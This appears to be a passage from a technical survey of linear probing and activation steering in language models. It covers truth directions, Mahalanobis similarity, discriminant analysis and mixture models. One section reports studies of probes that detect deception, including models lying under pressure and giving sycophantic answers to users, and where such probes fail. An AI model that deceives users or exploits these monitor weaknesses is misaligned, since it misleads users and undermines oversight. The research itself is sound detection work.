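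In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) trained separate directions for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models and found that they were not exact opposites. A difference of means cannot show this, because swapping the two classes only reverses the vector. But the two directions were unlikely to be exact opposites anyway, because the probes sort statements into more than two categories. For example, if three categories have equally distant means and each direction runs from the average of the other two means to the category's own mean, the "true" and "false" directions have a cosine similarity of −0.5 rather than −1.

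*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, using datasets for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

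They also failed on a dataset with inverted expectations. Its prompt instructs the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements break the instruction and count as lies. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Reversing its scores would give 0.72, so the probe still tracked literal truth to some extent, but with the opposite sign.

Part of the gap for sycophancy seems to come from the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The right mix of training examples can therefore differ between two versions of the same model.

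### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes is a poor guide to whether one will work on the other's data. Azizian and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.59, between this similarity and AUROC on the other task. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues used a version that weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it. For probes $a$ and $b$, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity is

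$$\cos_\Sigma(a, b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all test activations, with both classes pooled. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores, and each square root is the standard deviation of one probe's scores. The whole expression is therefore the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test examples.

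For example, suppose the test activations have a variance of 9 in the first coordinate, a variance of 0.01 in the second and no covariance. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, which suggests they are nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine similarity, however, is (9 − 0.09)/(9 + 0.09) = 0.98. The probes differ only in the sign of their weight on the second coordinate, which hardly varies, so they rank the examples almost identically.

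To predict how well each probe would transfer to a dataset, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues compared it with a reference probe trained on that dataset. A linear fit to Mahalanobis similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC ($R^2$ = 0.98), while one to ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) found $R^2$ values of at least 0.93 across three models, several layers and 24 datasets on truth, gender and general language tasks, compared with values as low as 0.06 for ordinary cosine similarity.

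Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte also prove that the relationship between Mahalanobis similarity and AUROC should be nearly linear. Let $s$ be the d' of the transferred probe on the target data, taken as negative if the probe ranks the classes backwards. If the classes are equally large and their scores are Gaussian, the AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. If the best linear probe separates the target classes very well, the transferred probe's Mahalanobis similarity to it is about $s/\sqrt{4 + s^2}$. Both rise quickly near $s = 0$ and then level off. For $s$ = 0, 1 and 2, the similarities are 0, 0.45 and 0.71, and the AUROCs are 0.50, 0.76 and 0.92.

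The measure is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them, because training the reference probe requires labelled examples from the target dataset, and a researcher who has those can measure the AUROC directly. The measure also works less well for the difference of means, for which $R^2$ fell to 0.79. The proof assumes that the reference probe is the best linear separator for the target data, but the difference of means usually isn't the best separator when activations vary more in some directions than in others.

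Even so, the results weaken one common argument for separate truth representations, which is that probes trained on different examples have low cosine similarity. Two probes can be nearly perpendicular because they differ in thousands of directions along which activations barely vary, so low cosine similarity is weak evidence of how the model represents truth. Poor transfer, however, is a real difference in how the probes rank examples.

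### Types of deception

Deception is more varied than false statements, and includes concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether one probe can detect all of it. They trained probes on pairs of prompts in which the model states the same fact, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to be deceptive. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probes would learn the intent rather than whether the fact was true.

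The wording of the instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 2.5% for the choice of training facts. Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses.

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard instruction about honest and deceptive people | 0.689 |
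| One probe chosen for the best average on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last row is optimistic because it shows the highest of many results, selected on the same data used to report them. Two checks suggest that at least part of the gain is real. Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe that ranked first on one half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial datasets for the 16 types, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases but was among the best three in only eight.

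On a dataset in which models lie under pressure about facts they know, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so more often than not it scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Natarajan and colleagues suggest a reason, based on a case in which the model plays a Boeing spokesperson ordered to protect the company. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because telling the truth went against the assigned role. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies classified the answer correctly. As in the dataset with inverted expectations, telling the literal truth here conflicts with following the prompt.

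The study does not rule out a universal probe. Its best single probe came from one pair of instructions and was selected from many candidates, rather than trained on all types together. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. They outperformed the best matched probes by more than the matched probes outperformed the single probe. Much of the performance loss may therefore come from the difference between artificial instructions and realistic lies, although the dataset-specific probes may also rely on cues unrelated to deception.

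Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Some prompts ordered the model to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to. For each setting, Luikham computed a difference-of-means vector over the response tokens. The vectors from the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. At the last token of the prompt, the similarities were only 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission.

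Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, while the best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 on spontaneous deception. Ordinary cosine similarity cannot explain this difference because it is the same in both directions. The Mahalanobis version can differ because it depends on the covariance of the test data. Instructed deception was also easier to detect when probes were trained and tested on the same setting, with an AUROC of 1.000 compared with 0.981 for spontaneous deception. Another language model labelled the spontaneous responses, and errors in those labels would lower the scores on that setting.

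A classifier that distinguished fabrication, omission and honesty transferred much worse. Trained on instructed examples and tested on spontaneous ones, it recognized 99.5% of honest responses but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. It may have learned the wrong directions, but it could also have labeled too many responses "honest" because its thresholds were badly placed. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, so a probe can keep a high AUROC on new data and still need a new threshold.

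### Several directions without several clusters

These results show that a concept can have several directions, but they don't prove that its activations form several clusters. In the polarity example, the class of true statements has two centres, 2 units apart. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the centres are four standard deviations apart and the class has two peaks. With a standard deviation of 2, they are one standard deviation apart and the two groups merge into a single peak. Even then, the probe built from affirmative statements ranks negated statements backwards, with an AUROC of 0.32, because the displacements cause the failure in both cases.

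The city statements form visible groups in the plots by Schouten and Bloem, where one direction separates affirmative from negated statements. But the dataset contains only two sentence patterns, so it has no intermediate cases to fill the gap between groups. Ordinary text also contains claims with "hardly", "it is doubtful that" or a double negative. The tests described earlier could check whether activations on such text form separate clusters or a continuous range.

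The clusters that Natarajan and colleagues report are groups of probes whose scores are correlated. One group contains the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, with an average correlation of 0.85. This shows that six differently worded instructions led to similar rankings, but the grouping would look much the same whether the activations formed one cloud or many.

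### The case for a shared direction

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue that poor transfer between pairs of datasets is compatible with a general truth direction. A single probe trained on all their datasets, including sycophantic lies and inverted expectations, performed about as well on each as the best probe for that dataset. Training on a single dataset did not find this general direction.

A successful joint probe does not by itself show that the datasets share anything. Suppose truth displaces activations by (1, 0) in one domain and by the perpendicular vector (0, 1) in another. A probe along (1, 1) detects truth in both. Because it combines only those two directions, it would be useless in a third domain where truth displaced activations along a third coordinate.

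Transfer to kinds of statements absent from the training data is therefore stronger evidence. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), cited by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25 percentage points of accuracy on other tasks, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets generalized well to new ones. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements at layer 25. Arithmetic and geography have little wording in common, so the most natural explanation is a shared representation of correctness. Text probability is a less likely explanation, because Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tended to be false.

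General and domain-specific truth directions can also coexist. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations and repeated this to get five perpendicular directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a scenario about insider trading. They then removed these five directions, along with others shared by only some of the domains. Probes trained on what was left were still accurate in their own domain, which shows that each domain also has its own information about truth. They were close to chance in other domains, as expected after the shared directions were removed.

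A difference of means mixes the general and specific parts. Balancing the subtypes cancels the specific parts for negation, but not always for other subtypes. A direction that detects truth in all the training domains also may not be the right one for steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along the general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along most of the specific directions slightly improved it.

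## Discriminant analysis as a correction for spread

Wide spread within the classes can make a difference of means a poor probe, even when the concept displaces every activation by the same vector. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, corrects the difference of means for this spread. The corrected direction can detect a concept far better, but it tends to steer worse, and it does not help with clusters that need different displacements.

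### Fisher's direction

Let $\Sigma$ be the within-class covariance matrix. The average scores of the two classes along a direction $w$ differ by $w \cdot v$, and the scores within a class have variance $w^\top \Sigma w$, so the squared discriminability index is

$$d'(w)^2 = \frac{(w \cdot v)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}.$$

Fisher's direction is the $w$ that makes this ratio as large as possible. One way to find it is to rescale the space until the classes spread equally in every direction, by replacing each activation $h$ with $\Sigma^{-1/2}h$. The difference of means becomes $\Sigma^{-1/2}v$. When the spread is equal in every direction, the best probe points straight along the difference of means, so it gives the score

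$$(\Sigma^{-1/2}v) \cdot (\Sigma^{-1/2}h) = (\Sigma^{-1}v) \cdot h.$$

Fisher's direction in the original space is therefore $\Sigma^{-1}v$. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no score, linear or nonlinear, has a higher AUROC than the projection onto this direction.

For example, suppose the difference of means is (1, 1) and the two coordinates are independent within each class, with variances of 9 and 0.25. Along the difference of means, d' is 0.66 and the AUROC is 0.68. Fisher's direction divides each coordinate of $v$ by its variance, which gives (1/9, 4). A probe along this direction relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, where the classes overlap less, and has a d' of 2.03 and an AUROC of 0.92. The two directions are 43 degrees apart, but they would coincide if the variances were equal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*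 notes this for the general case of equal, spherical covariances.

### The regularised family

When researchers have fewer examples than coordinates, as they usually do, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so they add a multiple of the identity matrix $I$ to it:

$$w_\lambda = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} v.$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, $\lambda I$ dominates $\Sigma$ and $w_\lambda$ points along the plain difference of means. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the correction for spread grows. Sadeghi and Becker measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate, because raw values differ greatly between models. In the example above, $\tau$ is 4.625.

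| $\lambda$ | Angle from the difference of means | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher's direction) | 43° | 0.92 |
| 0.1$\tau$ | 41° | 0.92 |
| $\tau$ | 25° | 0.79 |
| 10$\tau$ | 5° | 0.69 |
| Infinite (difference of means) | 0° | 0.68 |

The angle between $v$ and $\Sigma^{-1}v$ depends on how uneven the spread is. If $\kappa$ is the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest, their cosine similarity is at least $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(1+\kappa)$. The added term reduces $\kappa$, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) remarks. In the example, setting $\lambda = \tau$ lowers $\kappa$ from 36 to 2.8.

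With fewer training examples than coordinates, the family's direction as $\lambda$ approaches 0 tends to the part of $v$ that is perpendicular to every training example's deviation from its class mean, rather than to Fisher's direction. Like the directions fitted to noise in earlier sections, this direction separates its training data perfectly even if the labels are random, so only held-out examples can show whether it works.

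The earlier "cat" and "happy" example has this form. Within each class, activations vary only along (1, 1), the "happy" direction. The difference of means is (1, 0). Its component perpendicular to the "happy" direction is (0.5, −0.5), which is half of the cat detector (1, −1).

### Where probing and steering work best

Sadeghi and Becker measured both uses along the whole family in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used true and false answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. They computed 13 regularised directions and the difference of means from half of each dataset and tested them on the other half.

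The steering measure for truthfulness was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was". The comparison used the same small side effect for every direction, measured on 200 neutral sentences.

The best probes lay near $\lambda = \tau$ and had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The best steering directions lay much closer to the difference of means, at $\lambda$ between 10$\tau$ and 316$\tau$, for both concepts in all three models. In a sweep over ten layers per model, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the difference of means did not steer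 truthfulness at all.

It is less clear whether the plain difference of means is the best steering vector. In their main experiment, Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from texts that differed from the steering prompts, so they repeated the experiment with matched texts. They chose the best direction on one half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other half. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the effect of the difference of means.

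| Concept and model | $\lambda = \tau$, original texts | $\lambda = \tau$, matched texts | Best direction, original texts | Best direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
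| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With the original texts, a mild correction for spread improved sentiment steering by 27% to 56%, but most of this gain disappeared with matched texts. The ratios for truthfulness in Gemma were large mainly because the effect of the difference of means itself fell from 0.56 to 0.19. At some other layers, a mild correction also improved truthfulness steering. A researcher who wants to steer a model can therefore start with the difference of means and try a mild correction, but the best probe may not steer well.

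A vector can steer a model even when it is almost useless as a probe. In Gemma, the differences of means had AUROCs of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but adding them changed the model's answers in the intended direction. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of the vector that neither detects the concept nor affects the output. Sampling error in Gemma's most variable directions could produce such a component.

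The gap between the two uses was smaller for a third concept, "unknown", which marks questions that the model failed to answer correctly in six attempts. Steering toward it raised the rate at which the models declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where their wrong answers had been inconsistent, but by only 2 to 5 points where they had repeated the same wrong answer. In Qwen and Gemma, the best probe direction raised this rate about as much as the difference of means did.

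### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained in a 2014 paper on brain recordings why detection and intervention need different vectors. A filter is a vector used to extract a signal from measurements, and a pattern is the vector along which the measurements move when the signal changes. Fisher's direction is a filter, while the difference of means is a pattern if the two classes differ only in that signal.

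Multiplying a filter by the covariance of all activations, with both classes pooled, gives its pattern. If a share $\pi$ of the examples has the concept, this covariance is $\Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)vv^\top$, and

$$\left(\Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)vv^\top\right)\Sigma^{-1}v = \left(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v\right)v.$$

The resulting pattern points along $v$. In the example with variances 9 and 0.25 and equally large classes, the filter (1/9, 4) has the pattern (2.03, 2.03), which is parallel to the difference of means (1, 1). Adding the filter to an activation would change the second coordinate 36 times as much as the first, even though the concept changes both equally.

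If the model responds only to the part of a push that lies along $v$, the effect of steering is proportional to the strength of the push times its cosine similarity with $v$. Directions at the probing end of the family had cosine similarities of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. Predictions based on this assumption matched the shape of the steering curves, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 between predicted and measured effects. They underestimated the effect for sentiment in Llama and Qwen and for both concepts in Gemma, so the part of a push perpendicular to $v$ sometimes matters too.

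Sadeghi and Becker also found that filters and patterns have to be transferred between models differently. They fitted linear maps that predict one model's activations from another's on neutral text. A steering vector is a displacement, so it can pass through the map directly. To use a probe from model A in model B, a researcher has to map B's activations back to A and score them there. When treated as a displacement, Gemma's difference of means steered the other two models 62% to 81% as strongly as their own vectors did, but it had almost no steering effect when treated as a probe.

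Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, while transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vector. The AUROC figures make the probes look better because AUROC changes little near its maximum. Measured by d', the probes kept 65% to 79%.

Image models allow a more direct test, because researchers can add a concept to a picture and observe how the activation moves. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and altered body parts in drawings of birds. At all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference of means was closer to the true displacements than a trained classifier's direction was. The classifier was better at separating the pictures. The concept activation vectors described at the start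 are trained classifiers, so they are also filters, even though researchers use them to study how a network would respond if a concept changed.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the distinction by training a model not to rely on a concept. Its version of the Waterbirds dataset shows every land bird on a land background and every water bird on a water background, so a model can predict the labels from either the bird or the background. The researchers computed a background direction from 64 birds pasted onto both backgrounds and penalized the model if its prediction depended on that direction. In a fully trainable vision model, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty.

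They then tried directions ranging from the filter to the pattern, and results improved steadily as the direction approached the pattern. The example above shows why. A linear readout (36, −1) has a dot product of 0 with the filter (1/9, 4), so a penalty along the filter would not change it. Its dot product with the actual displacement (1, 1) is 35, so its output still depends strongly on the concept. This supports choosing the difference of means to change how a model uses a concept, though steering a language model is a different intervention.

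### Pooling over tokens

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark, seems to contradict the finding that the difference of means is a weak probe. It tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The difference of means had an average AUROC of 0.942, and a trained linear probe had 0.940. On steering, where another language model rated the output from 0 to 2, the difference of means scored 0.239 and the trained probe 0.098. The steering result is consistent with the filter and pattern account, though prompting the model scored 0.894, far better than either vector.

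The detection result may be strong because AxBench uses every token of a text, while Sadeghi and Becker use only the last. Wu and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens to compute the vector, scored each token of a new text, and pooled the scores into one. Their paper describes this pooling as a maximum in one place and as a mean in another.

Averaging over tokens can partly replace LDA. Suppose that in the example above, the variance of 9 comes from noise that is independent for each token, while the variance of 0.25 reflects a property of the whole text. Averaging over 36 tokens reduces the first variance to 0.25 as well. The spread is then equal in both coordinates, the difference of means coincides with Fisher's direction, and its AUROC rises from 0.68 to 0.98. If all tokens in a text share the noise, averaging does not reduce it. Taking the maximum over tokens can detect a concept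 that appears in only a few words, but it also picks out the most extreme noise.

Sadeghi and Becker tested both kinds of pooling. The last token outperformed the maximum by 0.04 to 0.10 in AUROC, but they applied directions computed from last tokens to all the other tokens, which AxBench does not do. When they averaged the activations and recomputed the directions, AUROC changed by less than 0.02. They compared only the best direction in the family under each kind of pooling, so the results do not show how much averaging helps the plain difference of means.

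The choice of concepts probably matters as well. A classifier that only counted words reached an average AUROC of 0.914 on AxBench, so word counts are enough to detect many of the benchmark's concepts. Truthfulness in TruthfulQA depends much less on individual words. AxBench also did not test LDA, and its trained probe learned from only 144 texts per concept, so the tie between the two probes does not rule out a gain from correcting for covariance.

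### Confounded directions

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use covariance to remove confounds, such as topic or writing style, from a steering vector. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, compares one target concept with many others. It measures displacement from the grand mean $\mu_G$, the average of all the class means. For each class $c$, it computes a scatter matrix $S_c$, which combines the spread within the class with the distance of the class from the grand mean. For a target $t$, it then forms

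$$A_t = S_t - r\,\bar S,$$

where $\bar S$ is the average scatter of the other classes and $r$ sets its weight. The leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ are perpendicular directions along which the target class has much more scatter than the other classes. The steering vector is the part of $\mu_t - \mu_G$ that lies in the space spanned by the first $k$ of them. LDA shrinks a direction gradually as its variance grows, while this method keeps some directions in full and deletes the rest.

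To test the method, Xenos and colleagues drew about 90% of the training texts for ten AxBench concepts from one group of topics. The displacement from the grand mean then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell to 0.306, from 0.565 with balanced topics. After projection, the similarity was 0.07 and the score was 0.543. Deleting the known topic direction by hand gave a score of 0.583, so the method recovered most of the lost score without using topic labels.

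In the main experiments, it beat six other steering methods on all four benchmarks in all three models. On AxBench, it scored 0.36 to 0.47 points higher than the plain difference of means, on the scale from 0 to 2. Projecting the plain difference of means without changing the reference point added 0.28 to 0.36 points. Xenos and colleagues tuned $k$ and $r$ for each concept, which favours their method, but with fixed values it still beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 settings.

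This large gain from removing variable directions seems to conflict with the finding that steering works best near the difference of means. Differences in the training data may explain the conflict. TruthfulQA has true and false answers to the same questions, so topics largely cancel in the average. In AxBench, the texts with and without a concept respond to different instructions, which leaves more unrelated differences in the vector.

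LDA and Contrastive Covariance Steering do not remove a confound that consistently accompanies the concept, because such a confound varies little within the classes. The sparse-autoencoder method described earlier also keeps such confounds.

### Clusters counted as spread

LDA describes each class by its own mean and a covariance matrix shared by all classes. If a class has several clusters, LDA counts the distance between them as ordinary spread in the covariance.

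In the earlier sketch, the "absent" cloud was centred on (0, 0) and the "present" clouds on (6, 8) and (6, −8), all with a standard deviation of 2. When the two "present" clouds are equally large, LDA gives the same direction as the difference of means, because that difference is horizontal and the extra variance is vertical. If the upper cloud instead holds 70% of the "present" examples, the difference of means is (6, 3.2). The pooled variance is 4 horizontally and 30.9 vertically, mostly because of the gap between the two "present" clouds, so Fisher's direction is close to horizontal.

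| | Difference of means | Fisher's direction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Cosine similarity with the displacement to the larger cloud | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Cosine similarity with the displacement to the smaller cloud | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Discriminant analysis counts the gap between the two clouds as spread, which improves the probe here because both clouds lie equally far to the right. It does not fix steering, because the new direction fits the smaller cloud better but the larger cloud worse, and steering along it still reaches neither.

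LDA also has nothing to correct if the class means coincide, as in the earlier four-point example, because $\Sigma^{-1}v$ is zero whenever $v$ is.

### Quadratic and mixture discriminant analysis

Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) gives each class its own covariance matrix. It fits one Gaussian to each class and scores an activation by the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, which, apart from a constant, is

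$$\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0) - \tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma_1^{-1}(h-\mu_1).$$

If the two covariances are equal, the quadratic terms cancel and QDA's score reduces to LDA's. Otherwise, the score contains squares and products of coordinates. In the four-point example, with a little spread around each point, the coordinates are positively correlated in one class and negatively correlated in the other. QDA therefore gives the nonlinear probe described earlier, which multiplies the two coordinates.

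QDA can also help with the truth of affirmative and negated statements. In the earlier example, truth displaced affirmative statements by (1, 2) and negated ones by (1, −2), with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose there is also a third coordinate that averages 3 for affirmative statements and −3 for negated ones, like the direction that Schouten and Bloem found. With balanced data, LDA still uses only the first coordinate and has an AUROC of 0.92. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the coordinates measured from the overall mean, the QDA score is about $4x + 2.3yz$. This is roughly $4x + 7y$ for affirmative statements and $4x - 7y$ for negated ones, so the probe's direction depends on the kind of statement. Its AUROC is above 0.99.

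Fel and colleagues observed information of this kind in a real network. While training their vision model, they applied a linear erasure method to the background concept at a middle layer. At that layer, the two backgrounds had equal means, and a newly fitted linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.59. A nonlinear probe still exceeded 0.98 because the backgrounds' covariances had different orientations. Two layers later, a linear probe could detect the background again.

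QDA still assumes one Gaussian per class, so it cannot distinguish the two clouds at (6, 8) and (6, −8) from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. Hastie and Tibshirani's mixture discriminant analysis (1996) can, because it describes each class as a weighted sum of several Gaussians. All the Gaussians share one covariance matrix, which measures spread around the cluster centres rather than around the class mean, so the gap between clusters no longer counts as spread.

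Fitting alternates between two steps. The first estimates the probability that each example belongs to each cluster of its own class, and the second uses these probabilities as weights to recompute the cluster sizes, centres and shared covariance. Unlike a mixture model of unlabelled activations, this model uses the class labels during fitting. A new activation's score is again the log ratio of the two class densities.

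The table shows how many numbers each method has to estimate for activations with 4,096 coordinates. A covariance matrix for these activations contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers.

| Method | Mean vectors | Numbers in covariance matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2 | 0 |
| LDA | 2 | 8.4 million |
| QDA | 2 | 16.8 million |
| Mixture discriminant analysis, 3 clusters per class | 6 | 8.4 million |
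| The same with a separate covariance for each cluster | 6 | 50.3 million |

A few hundred or a few thousand examples are too few to estimate any of these covariance matrices reliably without further restrictions. Friedman's regularised discriminant analysis (1989) shrinks the separate covariances of QDA toward a shared one and toward equal spread in every direction. Projecting the activations to, say, 20 dimensions first leaves only 420 distinct entries to estimate across two covariance matrices, but the projection may discard the concept.

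The extra centres in mixture discriminant analysis add few parameters, but the researcher has to choose the number of clusters and, as with k-means, risks dividing a single round cloud. The method is also designed for detection, so it estimates where the clusters of each class lie but not which "present" cluster an activation from a given "absent" cluster should move to.

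## Describing a concept with mixture models and regions

Mixture discriminant analysis gives each class several centres, but it needs labelled examples and describes one concept at a time. Other methods map the whole activation space without labels, draw a curved boundary around a concept's activations, or keep several directions of variation. These methods record more detail about a concept than the difference of means does. The detail helps in some tests, but much of it reflects particular words and topics, and its benefit for steering is less clear.

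### Gaussian mixtures and responsibilities

A Gaussian mixture describes a distribution as a weighted sum of Gaussians, its components. If component $k$ has weight $\pi_k$, centre $m_k$ and covariance $C_k$, the density at an activation $x$ is

$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid m_k, C_k),$$

where the weights add up to 1. The responsibility of a component for $x$ is the probability that this component produced it. By Bayes' rule, this is the component's share of the density at $x$:

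$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid m_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid m_j, C_j)}.$$

For example, suppose a one-dimensional mixture has two components with means 3 and −3, weights 0.7 and 0.3, and standard deviations of 1. The overall mean is 0.7×3 − 0.3×3 = 1.2.

| Position | Density | Responsibility of the component at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.279 | above 0.999 |
| 1.2 (the mean) | 0.055 | above 0.999 |
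| 0 | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| −1 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| −3 | 0.120 | below 0.001 |
| 10 | below 10⁻¹¹ | above 0.999 |

The density at the mean is about a fifth of the density at the main peak. A single Gaussian with the same mean and variance would peak at that mean, 1.2, and overestimate the density there by a factor of 2.5.

Responsibilities only compare the components with one another. The component at 3 has almost full responsibility for an activation at 10, even though the activation is seven standard deviations from the component's centre. A researcher therefore also has to check the density before treating an activation as typical of a cluster.

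### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Thousands of components with full covariance matrices would have far too many numbers to estimate. A mixture of factor analyzers needs fewer because it assumes that the activations in each component vary mainly along a few directions:

$$x = m_k + W_k z + \varepsilon.$$

The vector $z$ holds the values of a few hidden factors, and the columns of $W_k$ are the directions in which these factors move the activation. The term $\varepsilon$ is independent noise in each coordinate. With 4,096 coordinates and ten factors, a component needs about 45,000 numbers for its centre and directions. Rotating the factors gives an equivalent model, so only the subspace that the directions span has a fixed meaning.

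The model splits an activation into a region and an offset within it. Suppose the most likely component has centre (5, 2), one factor with direction (2, 2), and noise variance 1 in each coordinate. For the activation (7, 5), the best estimate of the factor's value is 10/9. The model therefore describes the activation as the centre (5, 2) plus an offset of 10/9 × (2, 2) ≈ (2.2, 2.2), and treats the remaining (−0.2, 0.8) as noise.

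In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted such mixtures to two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components with ten factors each and trained every mixture, without concept labels, on 100 million activations from a large text collection. They placed the initial centres with k-means, then used gradient descent to adjust the centres, directions, noise and weights together so that the training activations became as probable as possible.

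Some of the regions are narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others are broad, such as one for film and fiction genres. Moving an activation toward the centre of the genre region promoted words such as "thriller" and "sitcom", while single factors promoted fantasy or television words. Narrow regions became more common in Gemma as the number of components grew, but most regions in Llama remained broad even with 32,000 components.

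Related regions tend to be neighbours. Among 670 components, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. For example, emotions occupy several neighbouring regions, including ones for happiness and surprise. As with k-means, this arrangement does not prove that emotions form separate clusters.

### Finding the part of an activation that matters

Shafran and colleagues tested whether the mixtures isolate information the model uses. In each task, a method has to find the part of an activation that carries one variable, so that changing that part changes the model's answer. The variables were the continent, country and language associated with a place, and the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. For this test, they trained smaller mixtures on the task data and used labels to select the relevant components.

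The table compares accuracy (in percent) with that of sparse autoencoders and two supervised methods. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns which coordinates to change, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a linear subspace.

| Model and variable | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
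| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
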